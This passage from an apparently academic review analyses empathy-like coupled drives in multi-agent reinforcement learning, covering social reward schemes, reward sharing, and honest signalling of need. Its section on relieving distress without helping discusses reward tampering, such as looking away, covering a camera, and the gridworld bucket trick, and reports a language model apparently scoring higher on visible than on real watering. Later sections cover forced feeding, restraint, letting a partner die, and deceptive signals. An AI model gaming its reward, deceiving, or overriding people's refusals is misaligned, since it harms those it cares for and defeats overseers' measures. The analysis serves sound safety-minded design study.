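where $C$ measures how many different states the other agent can reach, or how varied its future states are likely to be. In one test, the other agent wants an apple behind a door, which stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper does not need to know about the apple, because an open door gives the other agent more places to go.

This measure can miss hunger. In Yoshida and Man's field, an agent moves normally until its energy falls below −0.7, so a helper that looked only a few steps ahead would not notice the hunger before then. The problem is worse in the food-sharing task, where the Partner has no choices and its future varies only in whether its energy is high or low. A helper that maximised this variety would do better by sometimes leaving the Partner hungry than by always keeping it full.

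Other methods depend on what the partner does. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an agent for changing what others do. Its total reward is $\alpha e_k+\beta c_k$, where $e_k$ is the ordinary reward, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and the influence is

$$c_k=\sum_{j\neq k}D_{\text{KL}}\big[p(a_j\mid a_k,s_j)\,\|\,p(a_j\mid s_j)\big].$$

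$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Here it compares agent $j$'s likely actions given what agent $k$ has just done with $j$'s likely actions on average. In Clean Up, one agent learned to move only when it was pursuing an apple, so its movements showed the others where apples had grown. The group's total reward rose. However, a threat can change behaviour as much as a useful signal can, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative.

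Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, had agents give away part of their own reward. Agent $i$ gives agent $j$ the fraction

$$f_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\ \frac{Q_i(\mathbf a)-\mathbb E_{a'_j}\big[Q_i(\mathbf a_{-j},a'_j)\big]}{M}\Big).$$

The numerator is how much better agent $j$'s actual action is for agent $i$ than the action $i$ would have expected, with everyone else's actions unchanged. The constant $M$ keeps the gifts from exceeding what the giver has. So an agent gives most to those who have been unexpectedly helpful, and nothing to those who have harmed it. This is closer to reciprocity, though Kong and colleagues call it empathy. Since the Partner in the food-sharing task cannot act, neither a reward for influence nor gifts of this kind would give the Possessor any reason to feed it.

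The methods compare as follows:

| Social reward | What the helper must know | Does concern grow with need? | Does it stop when the need is met? | Can it reward the partner's loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | The partner's reward | Only if the partner's reward does | Only if the partner's reward does | No |
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's rewards | Only when the partner has less | It stops when they are equal | Yes |
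| Target ratio | Everyone's rewards | Only relative to the helper's own reward | It stops at the target ratio | Yes |
| Swapped places | The partner's situation | It depends on the helper's own values | It depends on the helper's own values | Yes, with drive-reduction rewards |
| Preserved choice | Which states the partner can reach | Only if need limits choice | No | Yes, if hunger adds variety |
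| Influence | How the partner responds | No | No | Yes |
| Gifts for helpfulness | How the partner's actions affect the helper | No | No | No |
| Coupled squared drive | The partner's internal state | Yes | Yes | No |

### How much reward agents must share

Game theorists can calculate how much agents need to share before selfish behaviour stops paying. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, considered $n$ agents that each keep a fraction $s$ of their reward and divide the rest equally among the others:

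$$r'_i=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest $s$ at which every agent still does best by cooperating. It is 3/4 in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting earns a player one point and cooperating gives the other player three.

Dividing the formula by $s$ gives the coupling weight on each of the others, $w=(1-s)/\big((n-1)s\big)$. The results then become easier to compare:

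| Game | Players | Self-interest level | Equivalent *w* for each partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Stag Hunt and Chicken | 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.40 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.50 |

When a third player joins the prisoner's dilemma, the self-interest level falls only because the agent now has two partners and keeps a smaller share for itself. The weight on each partner stays at one third, so the lower level does not mean that cooperation has become harder.

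Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had to estimate the levels in the last two rows by experiment, in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*. They trained agents without sharing, adding players one at a time until there were seven, and then increased the amount of sharing in steps. In Commons Harvest, a version of Harvest, selfish groups soon ate every apple. The group averaged 295 points per episode at $s = 0.33$ and 540 at $s = 0.29$. The estimated levels are strict because the agents had to unlearn selfish habits. Agents that had trained alone learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing.

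In a third game, with different kinds of mushrooms, more sharing slightly reduced the total reward. Eating the mushrooms that benefited everyone was already the best policy for a selfish agent, but the reward came so late that agents did not learn this policy in ordinary training. Uncoupled agents may therefore fail to help because they cannot learn a distant benefit, and the same may be true in Yoshida and Man's field. *SocialJax* (2025) found that some sharing was necessary for good results in every game it tested, but warns that full sharing makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions earned a reward.

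After training with shared rewards in Clean Up, one agent cleaned the river full-time, picked no apples, and received only its share of the others' points. An agent with a body could not survive this way, because a share of another agent's reward is not food. Mohamed and colleagues also found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. With a squared drive, each additional unit of the cleaner's hunger would add more than the last to its own drive and to the drive of every agent coupled to it. Coupled agents might therefore learn to take turns cleaning or to bring the cleaner apples, whereas a fixed reward per apple gives them no reason to do either.

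Mohamed and colleagues spread the burden differently, by tracking each agent's estimated rewards across episodes and giving less weight to further gains by an agent that was ahead. In Escape Room, the agents then shared the job of pulling the lever, which the same ones had previously done every time.

### Who sets the scale

Giving any weight to a partner's reward assumes that one point means the same to both agents. Willis and colleagues state this assumption, since their method requires a common currency that all players value equally. Multiplying every player's rewards by ten leaves the self-interest level unchanged. But if a designer multiplies only one partner's rewards by ten, a helper that shares them will give that partner ten times as much priority, even though the partner's needs have not changed.

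In homeostatic coupling, the helper's designer decides how much the partner's needs count by choosing the partner's set point, drive function and weight. The partner therefore cannot gain priority by changing the scale of its own rewards, as it could if the helper shared those rewards directly. But the designer may get the scale wrong, for example by treating a 10% drop in a robot's battery as equal to a 10% drop in a patient's blood oxygen.

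Data about people could replace some of these guesses. *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) takes the weight of a guilt-like penalty from published measurements of human brains and behaviour, then tests the agents on the task the people performed. A designer could set the strength of coupling in a similar way, by measuring how much people will give up to relieve another person's hunger. That strength would reflect how much people care about one another's needs, which may be too little for a care robot.

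## Relieving shared distress without helping

A coupled agent is rewarded when the distress it registers in its partner falls, even if the partner's actual distress does not. For example, an agent that covers its own camera may register no distress while its partner remains just as hungry. Published simulations of coupled agents have shown only one such mismatch, the indiscriminate feeding described earlier, but most of them gave the agents no way to look away or interfere with a signal. The evidence for such shortcuts comes from people and from artificial learners without coupled drives.

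### When people can leave

Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, defend the *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, which holds that empathic concern gives people the ultimate goal of benefiting the other person. Psychologists had long assumed that people help others to benefit themselves, for instance by ending their own discomfort. Batson and Shaw predict that someone who feels only personal distress will leave if leaving is easy and help if leaving is hard.

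Daniel Batson and four colleagues tested this in 1981 with 44 students. Each student watched a woman called Elaine react badly to what seemed to be electric shocks, and was then asked to take her place. With easy escape, students who refused had already seen all they had to watch. With hard escape, they had to go on watching her. The researchers varied empathic concern by telling students that Elaine's values and interests were either like their own or unlike them. Each condition had eleven students:

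| | Took her place, easy escape | Took her place, hard escape |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine unlike the student | 2 | 7 |
| Elaine like the student | 10 | 9 |

A second experiment used a placebo to change how students interpreted their feelings. Among those who took their feelings for personal distress, 33% helped when escape was easy and 75% when it was hard. Among those who took them for empathic concern, 83% helped when escape was easy and 58% when it was hard.

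The groups were so small that a gap as large as the one between 2 and 7 would turn up about one time in twelve even if escape made no difference, though the second experiment found a similar gap. Critics also pointed out that students who left would still remember Elaine, so those who cared about her might have helped because they expected to feel bad afterwards if they didn't. Other critics argued that people partly see themselves in someone similar, so helping that person is not selfless.

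An engineer doesn't need to settle this dispute. Even if the critics are right, a helper whose distress would continue after it left has a reason to stay and help, so a coupled robot's distress also needs to continue after it leaves.

### Looking away

In *Social drives 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that human brains produce a "sympathy reward", which is positive when a friend seems happy and negative when a friend seems to suffer. This reward encourages people to relieve the friend's suffering, but it also encourages them to ignore it, most simply by looking away and thinking about something else.

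The same incentive is easy to create in Yoshida and Man's grid. Suppose the coupling weight is 0.5, the Partner's energy is −0.5, and the program drops the Partner's drive from the total whenever the Partner is out of view. Delivering a meal earns the Possessor 4.5 points, while turning away earns 12.5 at once. Feeding the Partner up to its set point would also earn 12.5 points, but it would take at least five meals and about fifty steps of fetching and carrying.

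In Yoshida and Man's basic simulations, the Possessor can't relieve shared distress by moving away or looking away, because the program adds the Partner's true drive wherever the Possessor is. A robot that relies on its own sensors needs some other rule for a partner it can't see. If it kept the last reading, it could feed its partner once, look away while the reading was good, and never look back. A better rule would predict the partner's decline, so that looking away brought no relief. In the grid, energy falls by 0.003 per step, so after 100 unobserved steps the estimate would drop from −0.5 to −0.8, and the estimated drive would rise from 0.25 to 0.64.

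Byrnes thinks brains do something similar. If people found only the sight of a spider unpleasant, they would learn to close their eyes. Brains avoid this by also making it unpleasant to believe that a spider is nearby. Likewise, people can be upset by the suffering of a friend who is far away. But they can still relieve their distress without helping, by persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, unimportant, an enemy, or hardly a person.

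Most of these have counterparts in a coupled agent. Treating the partner as unimportant lowers *w*, and treating it as an enemy makes *w* negative. A designer can prevent both by fixing the weight so that learning cannot change it. A false belief that the partner is well is harder to prevent, because the agent has to keep revising its estimate of the partner's state.

Byrnes asks why people pay attention to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that they enjoy imagining how compassionate they look to others, that anxiety holds their attention, and that love and an interest in other people also contribute. A robot with a coupled drive has none of these unless its designers add them.

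### Blocking the signal

An agent could also stay beside its partner and interfere with the signal between them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this *RF-input tampering*. The agent gets more reward by changing the inputs to its reward function (RF) than by doing its task.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built a small test of this problem. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward depends on how many plants *look* watered. One cell contains a bucket, and an agent that steps into it wears the bucket on its head and sees every plant as watered. The researchers also keep a score based on how many plants really are watered, which the agent never receives. They trained two standard learning algorithms on this and other tasks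 with similarly flawed rewards. Both learned to collect the visible reward well but did poorly on the hidden scores.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the tomato task to language models. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 for plants that looked watered and 3.4 for plants that were actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both. The gap is consistent with GPT-5-mini using the bucket, but the prompts mentioned neither the aim nor the reward, so it may have walked into the bucket without predicting the effect. An agent that stayed in the bucket could have scored about 55. The evidence from training is stronger. When they trained smaller models directly on the visible reward in other tasks from the suite, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened.

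A coupled agent could relieve shared distress without helping by blocking its own sensors, such as by covering its camera, or by altering the partner's display, such as by muffling its cry. In the rescue model by Feng and colleagues, where red indicates that an agent is in pain, hiding the partner's colour would stop the observer's pain units from firing just as a rescue does, so the learning algorithm would reward both. The agents in that model and in Yoshida and Man's self-decoder had no action that could change the display, so this shortcut remains a prediction for coupled agents.

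Whether blocking the view of a partner lowers the agent's drive depends on how the program handles a missing signal. Suppose a blocked camera returns five zeros to the self-decoder. If the encoder has no starting biases, a partner exactly at its set point also produces five zeros, so a blocked view would make the partner appear perfectly content. The program could instead treat every energy from −1 to 1 as equally likely, which gives an average drive of one third. Blocking the view of a comfortable partner would then raise the agent's drive, but blocking would still lower it whenever the partner's energy was below about −0.58, which is when the partner most needs help. The estimate therefore has to continue from the last reliable reading, as it does for a partner out of view.

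A second source of information makes tampering harder. Leike and colleagues describe *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which an agent can also learn a situation's reward from other situations, so it can detect and discard a corrupted observation. A care robot could compare its camera with a bed sensor and a nurse's notes, but this only helps if the robot cannot tamper with all three.

### Unwanted care

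Sometimes the partner's measured need falls even though the agent has not done what the partner needs or wants. Indiscriminate feeding, described earlier, is the mildest case. It can occur when the agent's observations leave out the partner's state, and including that state mostly prevents it. A penalty for overfeeding also limits it in Yoshida and Man's grid, but in Sanyal's controller the only limit is what the agent loses by giving food away.

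A more troubling possibility is that the helper restrains its partner. In Sanyal's equations, an agent that moves loses energy faster than one that stays still. Suppose a partner loses 0.003 per step when it walks and 0.001 when it rests. A meal of 0.1 then lasts 33 steps if the partner walks and 100 if it rests, so a helper that held its partner down could maintain the same energy level with a third as many meals. This could not happen in Sanyal's experiments because the partner is passive.

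Yoshida and Man's field removes that incentive, because energy falls at the same rate whether or not an agent moves. Its accident rule creates a different incentive, to keep one agent immobile, because accidents happen only while both agents can move. But an agent is immobile only when its energy is below −0.7, and its drive is then at least 0.49. For a helper that can make an ordinary rescue quickly, leaving the other agent in that state is much worse than an occasional accident.

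Byrnes argues that sympathy gives people some motive to put unhappy people into a machine that simulates a pleasant life, or to slip antidepressants into their drinks, regardless of what they say they want. He thinks the desire for other people's approval usually outweighs this motive. A sympathetic person may also relieve someone's pain now in a way that leaves them worse off later.

A designer could add respect for the partner's choices in two ways. One is to penalize the agent for overriding a refusal, but the agent can still override it when relief earns more than the penalty. If the penalty is 5 points, a helper will still force a meal on a partner at −0.9, because the meal earns 8.5. The other is to forbid the agent from acting on a partner who refuses, however distressed the partner is. This rule would prevent forced feeding and restraint, but it would also stop a robot from helping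 a delirious patient who refuses water. Somebody would have to decide who can overrule the patient, because the coupled drive cannot determine that.

### When a dead partner needs nothing

A dead partner has no hunger to measure, so the program needs a convention for its drive. Suppose a Partner is about to starve at an energy of −1. The Possessor is at its own set point, the coupling weight is 0.5, and the reward scale is 100. The Possessor can deliver a last-minute meal, which raises the Partner to −0.9, or let it die:

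| Drive assigned to a dead partner | Reward for the meal | Reward for letting it die |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 50 |
| 1, its last value | 9.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.5 | −50 |

If a dead Partner's drive is zero, the Possessor immediately gets the same reward from the Partner's death that it could otherwise get only by nursing the Partner all the way back to its set point. Later care can't yield more, because a living Partner gets hungry again.

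A Possessor with a healthy Partner and plenty of food would still do better to keep feeding the Partner, which would otherwise get hungrier for more than 300 steps before it died. But if the Possessor can do no better than hold the Partner's energy at a low level, then with a discount factor of 0.99, letting it starve scores higher once that level is below about −0.66. An action that killed the Partner quickly would score higher even at much milder levels of hunger.

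The underlying error is well known in work on single agents. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that whether an idealised agent seeks or avoids its own death can depend on the range its designer chooses for rewards. Death counts as a reward of 0 for ever, so it is the worst outcome if rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best if they run from −1 to 0. In the second case, the agent will take a fatal action whenever it has one. The per-step drive penalty discussed earlier falls in this second range.

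Programmers also make this mistake. According to *DERAIL* (2020), many implementations of *imitation learning*, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour, wrongly give final states a value of zero. DERAIL tests for the error with an agent that can alternate between two states or move to a third, which ends the run. In one version every reward is +1, and in the other every reward is −1. An algorithm biased towards ending runs does well in the second version, where quitting is correct, and badly in the first. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) also describes how agents with negative rewards end a run as soon as they can.

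*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) proposes giving the final state its own reward, which continues for ever. For a coupled agent, this means assigning a dead partner a lasting drive at least as high as any living partner could have. Yoshida and Man's agents and Sanyal's keep counting a dead partner's need, so they could not escape the shared drive by letting the partner die. No published simulation seems to have shown a coupled agent doing this.

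A permanently high drive need not disable the surviving agent. If the program adds the agents' drives together and rewards reductions in the total, the dead partner's constant contribution cancels out of every later reward, and the survivor can still look after itself and others.

### Coupling to the partner's real condition

Coupling an agent to a running estimate of its partner's state removes the reward for looking away, but only if the estimate stays accurate. If the reward could adjust the estimator during training, the agent would gain by learning to underestimate its partner's hunger. The reward never directly adjusts Yoshida and Man's self-decoder, but in a robot that also learned from its partner, the policy would determine where the robot looks and therefore what evidence the estimator receives. Regular checks that the robot cannot skip would limit this influence.

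Letting the policy observe the partner does not solve the problem, because the agent can use the observation to choose when to look away as well as to time its meals.

How an agent selects actions affects how soon it would find a shortcut, such as covering a camera. A learner like Yoshida and Man's has to try the shortcut by chance during training before the reward can reinforce it. A planner like Sanyal's could choose it at the first opportunity if its internal model predicted that it would lower the estimated distress.

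*Reward Function Design* (2025), also by Byrnes, suggests a possible safeguard. Many people avoid an addictive drug they know would be rewarding, because they judge the plan to take it by values they have already learned. An agent that had learned to value a well-fed partner might likewise reject the plan to cover its camera. But if it ever did cover the camera, further training would teach it to value that too. Byrnes considers pausing such learning before it fits the reward too closely, but thinks that stopping it after a set time would be too crude.

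To test directly whether an agent would relieve shared distress without helping, an experimenter could add an action to Yoshida and Man's grid that lets the Possessor draw a curtain between itself and the Partner. The experimenter would train three groups of Possessors. Behind the curtain, the shared drive would drop to zero in the first group, stay at the last reading in the second, and follow a prediction of the Partner's decline in the third. As in the tomato task, the experimenter would judge the agents by a score they never receive, in this case the Partner's true energy.

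## False need and unreturned concern

A partner can exploit a coupled agent by faking or exaggerating its need. It can also do so without deceit, by showing its need truthfully, accepting help and giving nothing back when it could. The two problems need different defences, because an agent that read its partner's state perfectly would detect false need but could still be exploited by a partner that never returns help.

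Neither problem can arise in the food-sharing task as Yoshida and Man built it, because the Partner cannot act or choose what to display. The figures below for that task are therefore calculated from the published rules, and nobody has yet run the experiment.

### What a false signal would earn

Suppose the Partner could control its display and always showed low energy. A Possessor with a coupling weight of 0.5 that looks one step ahead would pass food whenever its own energy was high and eat whenever it was low. Each time the Possessor passes food, it has a one-in-ten chance of going hungry, and it recovers by eating at the next step. If $L$ is the share of steps on which it is hungry, then $L = 0.1(1-L)$, so $L = 1/11$. The Possessor would therefore pass food on ten steps in eleven.

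| | Honest Partner | Partner that always shows low energy |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor passes food | 1 step in 11 | 10 steps in 11 |
| Partner is hungry | 1 step in 11 | 1 step in 110 |
| Possessor is hungry | 1 step in 110 | 1 step in 11 |

The lie swaps the two agents' outcomes. It leaves the Possessor exactly as well off as if it couldn't observe the Partner and passed food whenever it was full. The lie does no further harm at any weight below 1, because a hungry Possessor feeds itself before a Partner that looks equally hungry. At a weight above 1, a Possessor following the one-step rule would pass every meal to the lying Partner and, if it started at high energy, would starve after about 20 steps on average.

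This lie works only on a Possessor that has finished learning or that plans with a fixed model of what food does. If the Possessor were still learning, and its reward depended on the displayed need, passing food would never be rewarded, because the display would never change. The Possessor would learn to eat every meal, and the Partner would starve. The Partner could avoid this by showing high energy for one step after each meal and then low energy again, so that each meal appeared to bring relief. A Possessor following the one-step rule would then pass food on every second step, and eat on the steps when the Partner looked full.

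In the grid, where energy varies continuously, a Partner can exaggerate its need to varying degrees. Suppose both agents have an energy of −0.3. The Possessor earns 5 points by eating a meal and 2.5 by giving it to an honest Partner, so it eats. If the Partner displays an energy of −0.6, the Possessor expects 5.5 points from giving and feeds the Partner first. Doubling the displayed deficit has roughly the same effect as doubling the coupling weight.

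Too much food is harmful here, which limits how much a Partner can gain by exaggerating its need. A Partner that started at its set point, kept displaying a large deficit and couldn't refuse food would gain about 0.07 units of energy with each ten-step delivery. It would pass the fatal upper limit of 1 after roughly 150 steps. An agent with a set point therefore has less reason to lie than one that always wants more.

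### When signals stay honest

Biologists have studied this problem for decades, because a hungry chick and a greedy one can make the same noise. The zoologist Amotz Zahavi proposed that signals stay reliable when sending them puts the sender at a disadvantage. In 1991, John Maynard Smith applied the idea to signals between relatives with the *Sir Philip Sidney game*, named after an English statesman who was wounded in battle and gave his water to a comrade in greater need.

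Bergstrom and Lachmann analyse the game in *Signalling among relatives. I. Is costly signalling too costly?* (1997). One player, the donor, holds a drink that guarantees the survival of whoever drinks it. Going without it lowers the donor's chance of survival by $d$, and the other player's by $a$ if that player is needy or by a smaller amount, $b$, if healthy. Only the second player knows which is true, and that player can send a signal that costs $c$. Each player values its own survival plus $r$ times the other's, where $r$ is their relatedness.

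The donor wants to help a needy relative but not a healthy one, which requires

$$ra > d > rb.$$

A healthy player who lies gains $b$, pays $c$ for the signal, and loses $rd$ because a relative is now worse off. A needy player makes the same calculation with $a$ in place of $b$. Signals are therefore honest when

$$b - rd < c < a - rd.$$

With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.2$ and $d = 0.3$, a signal between relatives with $r = 0.5$ must lower the sender's fitness by more than 0.05 to stay honest. At $r = 0.75$ it need not lower fitness at all, because a healthy player would lose more through the harm to its relative than it gained from the drink. At $r = 0.25$ the donor keeps the drink even if the other player is needy, so a healthy player gains nothing by lying. Maynard Smith told Web of Stories that he hadn't thought about reliable signals without a loss of fitness until his model produced them.

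A coupling weight plays the same role as relatedness, except that it need not be equal in both directions. The weight that the *Partner* gives to the Possessor's hunger is the one that keeps the Partner honest. In the food-sharing task, an extra meal saves a full Partner from a one-in-ten chance of a hungry step, which lowers its drive by 0.29 units on average. Passing that meal raises the Possessor's drive by the same amount. An uncoupled Partner would be honest only if asking for food raised its own drive by more than 0.29 units. If the Partner were coupled to the Possessor with a weight of 0.5, an increase of 0.15 would be enough. If asking did not raise the Partner's drive at all, its signals would be reliable only if it gave the Possessor's hunger more weight than its own.

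*The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* finds that cost-free signals are likely to stay honest only where need varies widely, so that the least needy have much less to gain than the neediest. The food-sharing task shows that even a wide range may not be enough. A hungry Partner gains ten times as much from a meal as a full Partner does, but the full Partner still gains as much as the Possessor loses.

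The cost of signalling can also outweigh the benefit of communicating. In the example with $r = 0.5$, if nine in ten signallers are needy, both players do better when the donor always gives and nobody signals. The signal has to be costly enough to deter a healthy player from lying, however rare healthy players are, and needy players bear that cost every time they signal. In a version of the game where both players' condition varies continuously and evenly, Bergstrom and Lachmann find that costly signalling leaves both worse off at any relatedness below about 0.82, a range that includes full siblings, whose relatedness is 0.5.

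In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had reinforcement learners play the Sidney game for 500 rounds in each of 1,000 runs. With a relatedness of 0.8 and a low cost of giving, the donor learned always to give in 94.6% of runs, and the other player's most common strategy was never to signal. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi conclude that the game provides no incentive for honest signalling. But in the runs they report, the other player was always or never thirsty, so a signal gave the donor no new information. The result therefore provides little evidence about a partner whose need comes and goes.

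### Begging chicks

The best-studied signals of need are the calls and postures of nestlings. In a model by the biologist Charles Godfray, a hungrier chick gains more from extra food, so it begs harder. At equilibrium, each level of need produces its own level of begging, and the parent can tell how hungry a chick is from how hard it begs. Evidence that begging harms chicks has been hard to find. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* (2025) reports in its title that one expected harm was absent.

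Begging could still be honest. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) shows that an honest signal can do its sender no harm, or even benefit it, provided that sending a different signal would leave the sender worse off. An engineer who wants honest partners therefore has to make lying disadvantageous, which is different from penalizing signals in general.

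Parents may learn little about a chick's hunger from its begging. In *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger*, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido (2026) filmed 934 feedings in 24 broods of spotless starlings, and tested other chicks in the laboratory 30, 60 and 90 minutes after a meal. Chicks begged harder the longer they had gone without food, but posture and calls together reduced uncertainty about that time by less than 5%, and begging reliably separated only the extremes. The chicks need not be dishonest, since chicks in several states may share one signal. For a coupled agent the effect is similar to mild exaggeration, because moderate and severe hunger look alike.

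### Signals that evolve in robots

A robot's signals can become unreliable without anyone designing it to deceive. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated groups of ten robots in an arena with food and poison. The robots could flash a blue light, which they initially did at random. As they got better at staying near the food, the light became concentrated there, and other robots learned to follow it. Only eight could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

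The best-scoring fifth of the robots supplied the genomes for each new generation. After about 50 generations, robots flashed much less near food than near poison. Flashing near food never disappeared, because as the light revealed less, fewer robots followed it, and flashing became less of a disadvantage. At the end of 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near food, but 11.2% flashed there more than half the time.

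*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, a follow-up by Mitri, Floreano and Keller, varied how many members of a group were clones of one another. As relatedness rose, the light indicated the food more reliably and the robots foraged better. Among unrelated robots, the light was less reliable than in a control experiment where the robots couldn't see blue light, so hiding information had no benefit. The pattern was similar when robots lost points for flashing.

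These robots hid food rather than faking hunger, so the experiments are indirect evidence about coupled agents. But they suggest that an initially reliable display of need may become unreliable if partners can adapt it and gain from doing so.

### Herders who ask for too much

The Maasai of East Africa have a form of mutual aid called *osotua*, or "umbilical cord", in which no one keeps accounts or makes repayments. The Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* describes two rules. Herders ask only when they are in need, and only for as much as they need. Herders who are asked give as much as they can without becoming needy themselves.

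*Cooperation in an Uncertain World* (Aktipis, De Aguiar and colleagues, 2016) used a simulation to compare livestock loans with osotua, in which herders give according to need. Osotua did better when conditions were volatile. In an earlier version of the simulation, pairs of herds survived better with osotua transfers than with no transfers or with equally frequent transfers that didn't follow need.

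*In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* adds two kinds of cheat to such a model. Refusing to help always harms the herder who refuses in the long term, and the harm grows with the number of partners. Asking for help when not at risk does little or no harm. This may be partly because the second rule protects the giver.

In the simulated osotua partnerships, both herders own animals, so the one who asks too often this year may be the one who gives next year. The food-sharing Partner has nothing to give, so a Possessor that tolerates its exaggerations gets no insurance in return.

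### Taking without giving

Albarracin and colleagues show that a selfish partner can exploit an empathic agent without hiding anything. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Pairs of agents with $\lambda = 0.6$, a coupling weight of 1.5, cooperated in 95% of rounds. When one of these agents met a selfish partner, it kept cooperating while the partner defected, and earned 4.99 points less per round than the partner, out of a largest possible gap of 5.

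Better prediction didn't help the empathic agent against a program that always defected. It forecast the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated in at least 97% of rounds. It also had a module that estimated how much its partner cared about others, but the design kept the agent's own $\lambda$ fixed regardless of that estimate.

The gap of 4.99 overstates the agent's own loss. If it had also defected, it would have earned 1 point per round instead of roughly none, so cooperating lost it about one point and gained its partner about four. At any coupling weight above 0.25, the agent values that gain more than its own loss, so it would still cooperate if it forecast the outcome accurately.

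Under the same payoffs, cooperating with a cooperator loses an agent 2 points and gives its partner 3, which is worthwhile only at a weight above 0.67. An agent therefore needs less concern to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. At the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man use, an agent that predicted each move correctly and considered only the current round would cooperate with defectors and defect against cooperators.

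None of these agents has a homeostatic body, so losing the hundredth point matters no more to them than losing the first. A homeostatic helper gets hungrier as it gives, so if it places only moderate weight on its partner's drive, its own drive eventually outweighs its partner's. This would stop it from giving away everything, but the calculation for the lying Partner shows how much hunger it might still accept.

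Unreturned concern isn't always a fault. A care robot's patient may never do anything for the robot, and the designers want the robot to help anyway. Unreturned concern is a problem when the partner could help in return but doesn't, and an agent with a fixed coupling weight treats both cases alike.

### Checking the claim

The easiest way for a helper to verify a partner's need is to compare the partner's display with what the helper already knows. In the food-sharing calculation, an agent that has just received food is always at high energy on the next step, so a Partner that shows low energy at once must be lying. A lying Partner could avoid this by waiting one more step before showing low energy. An honest Partner is hungry that soon only one time in ten, so it would make five such claims in a row only once in 100,000 sequences. But a Partner that used energy faster because it was ill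 would produce the same record, and the helper would dismiss its claims even though its need had grown.

Direct inspection, such as measuring another robot's battery, avoids that mistake but introduces another. If an inspection wrongly rejects a tenth of honest claims at random, the honest Partner is hungry on 10% of steps instead of 9%, because the next inspection usually corrects the error. But if a sensor always misreads one partner, that partner starves after ten hungry steps, however often it asks.

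### Making lies expensive

A penalty of just over 0.29 units of drive per request would keep an uncoupled Partner honest in the food-sharing task. A hungry Partner gains 2.94 from a meal, so the penalty would remove a tenth of the benefit. This is tolerable on average, but partners would incur the penalty when they are least able to bear it. If asking for food used 0.03 units of energy in the grid, a Partner at −0.98 would die from making the request, and a partner too weak to ask would get no food.

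Penalising only lies is kinder than penalising every request. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) attributes honesty to the harm that signallers would suffer if they cheated, which honest signallers need not bear. If the Possessor inspected one request in ten, a penalty slightly worse than one extra hungry step would cancel the gain from lying. The Possessor would penalise an honest Partner only when an inspection was wrong.

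### Concern that depends on conduct

Albarracin and colleagues suggest making an agent's concern for its partner depend on how much concern it infers in return, but they have not implemented this. It would address a partner that is honest about its need but doesn't return concern, which inspection and costly signals can't do.

A crude version of this rule would also starve Partners that can't repay. Suppose the Possessor starts with a weight of 0.5 and cuts it by 10% after every meal the Partner doesn't repay. After 16 meals the weight is below 0.1, and a Possessor that looks one step ahead stops feeding a hungry Partner. An honest Partner needs a meal about every 11 steps, so it would starve after about 200 steps.

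A better rule would reduce concern only when a partner refuses help that it could have given. Osotua comes close, since it excuses a herder who has nothing to spare. Under such a rule, the helper has to judge both what its partner needs and what it can spare, and a partner can hide what it has, as the robots hid their food.

An agent that cuts its concern after one bad round could also keep a pair from returning to cooperation. In Albarracin and colleagues' simulations, pairs with high fixed concern soon resumed cooperating after an isolated defection, while pairs with low concern stayed in mutual defection.

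### Limiting how much to give

A cap on giving protects the helper without any judgment about its partner. In the food-sharing task it can also make the Partner honest. Suppose the Possessor waits a fixed number of steps after passing one meal before it will pass another. The table shows how often each agent would be hungry, again by calculation:

| Limit on giving | Honest Partner hungry | Lying Partner hungry | Possessor hungry, with a liar |
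|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| One meal every 4 steps | 11% | 14% | 2.5% |
| One meal every 10 steps | 28% | 35% | 1% |

Without a limit on meals, a Partner benefits from lying about its hunger. When meals are limited to one every four steps or more, the liar ends up hungrier than an honest Partner, because it uses up its claim while it is still full and then has to wait. An honest Partner at the four-step limit is hungry only slightly more often than with no limit.

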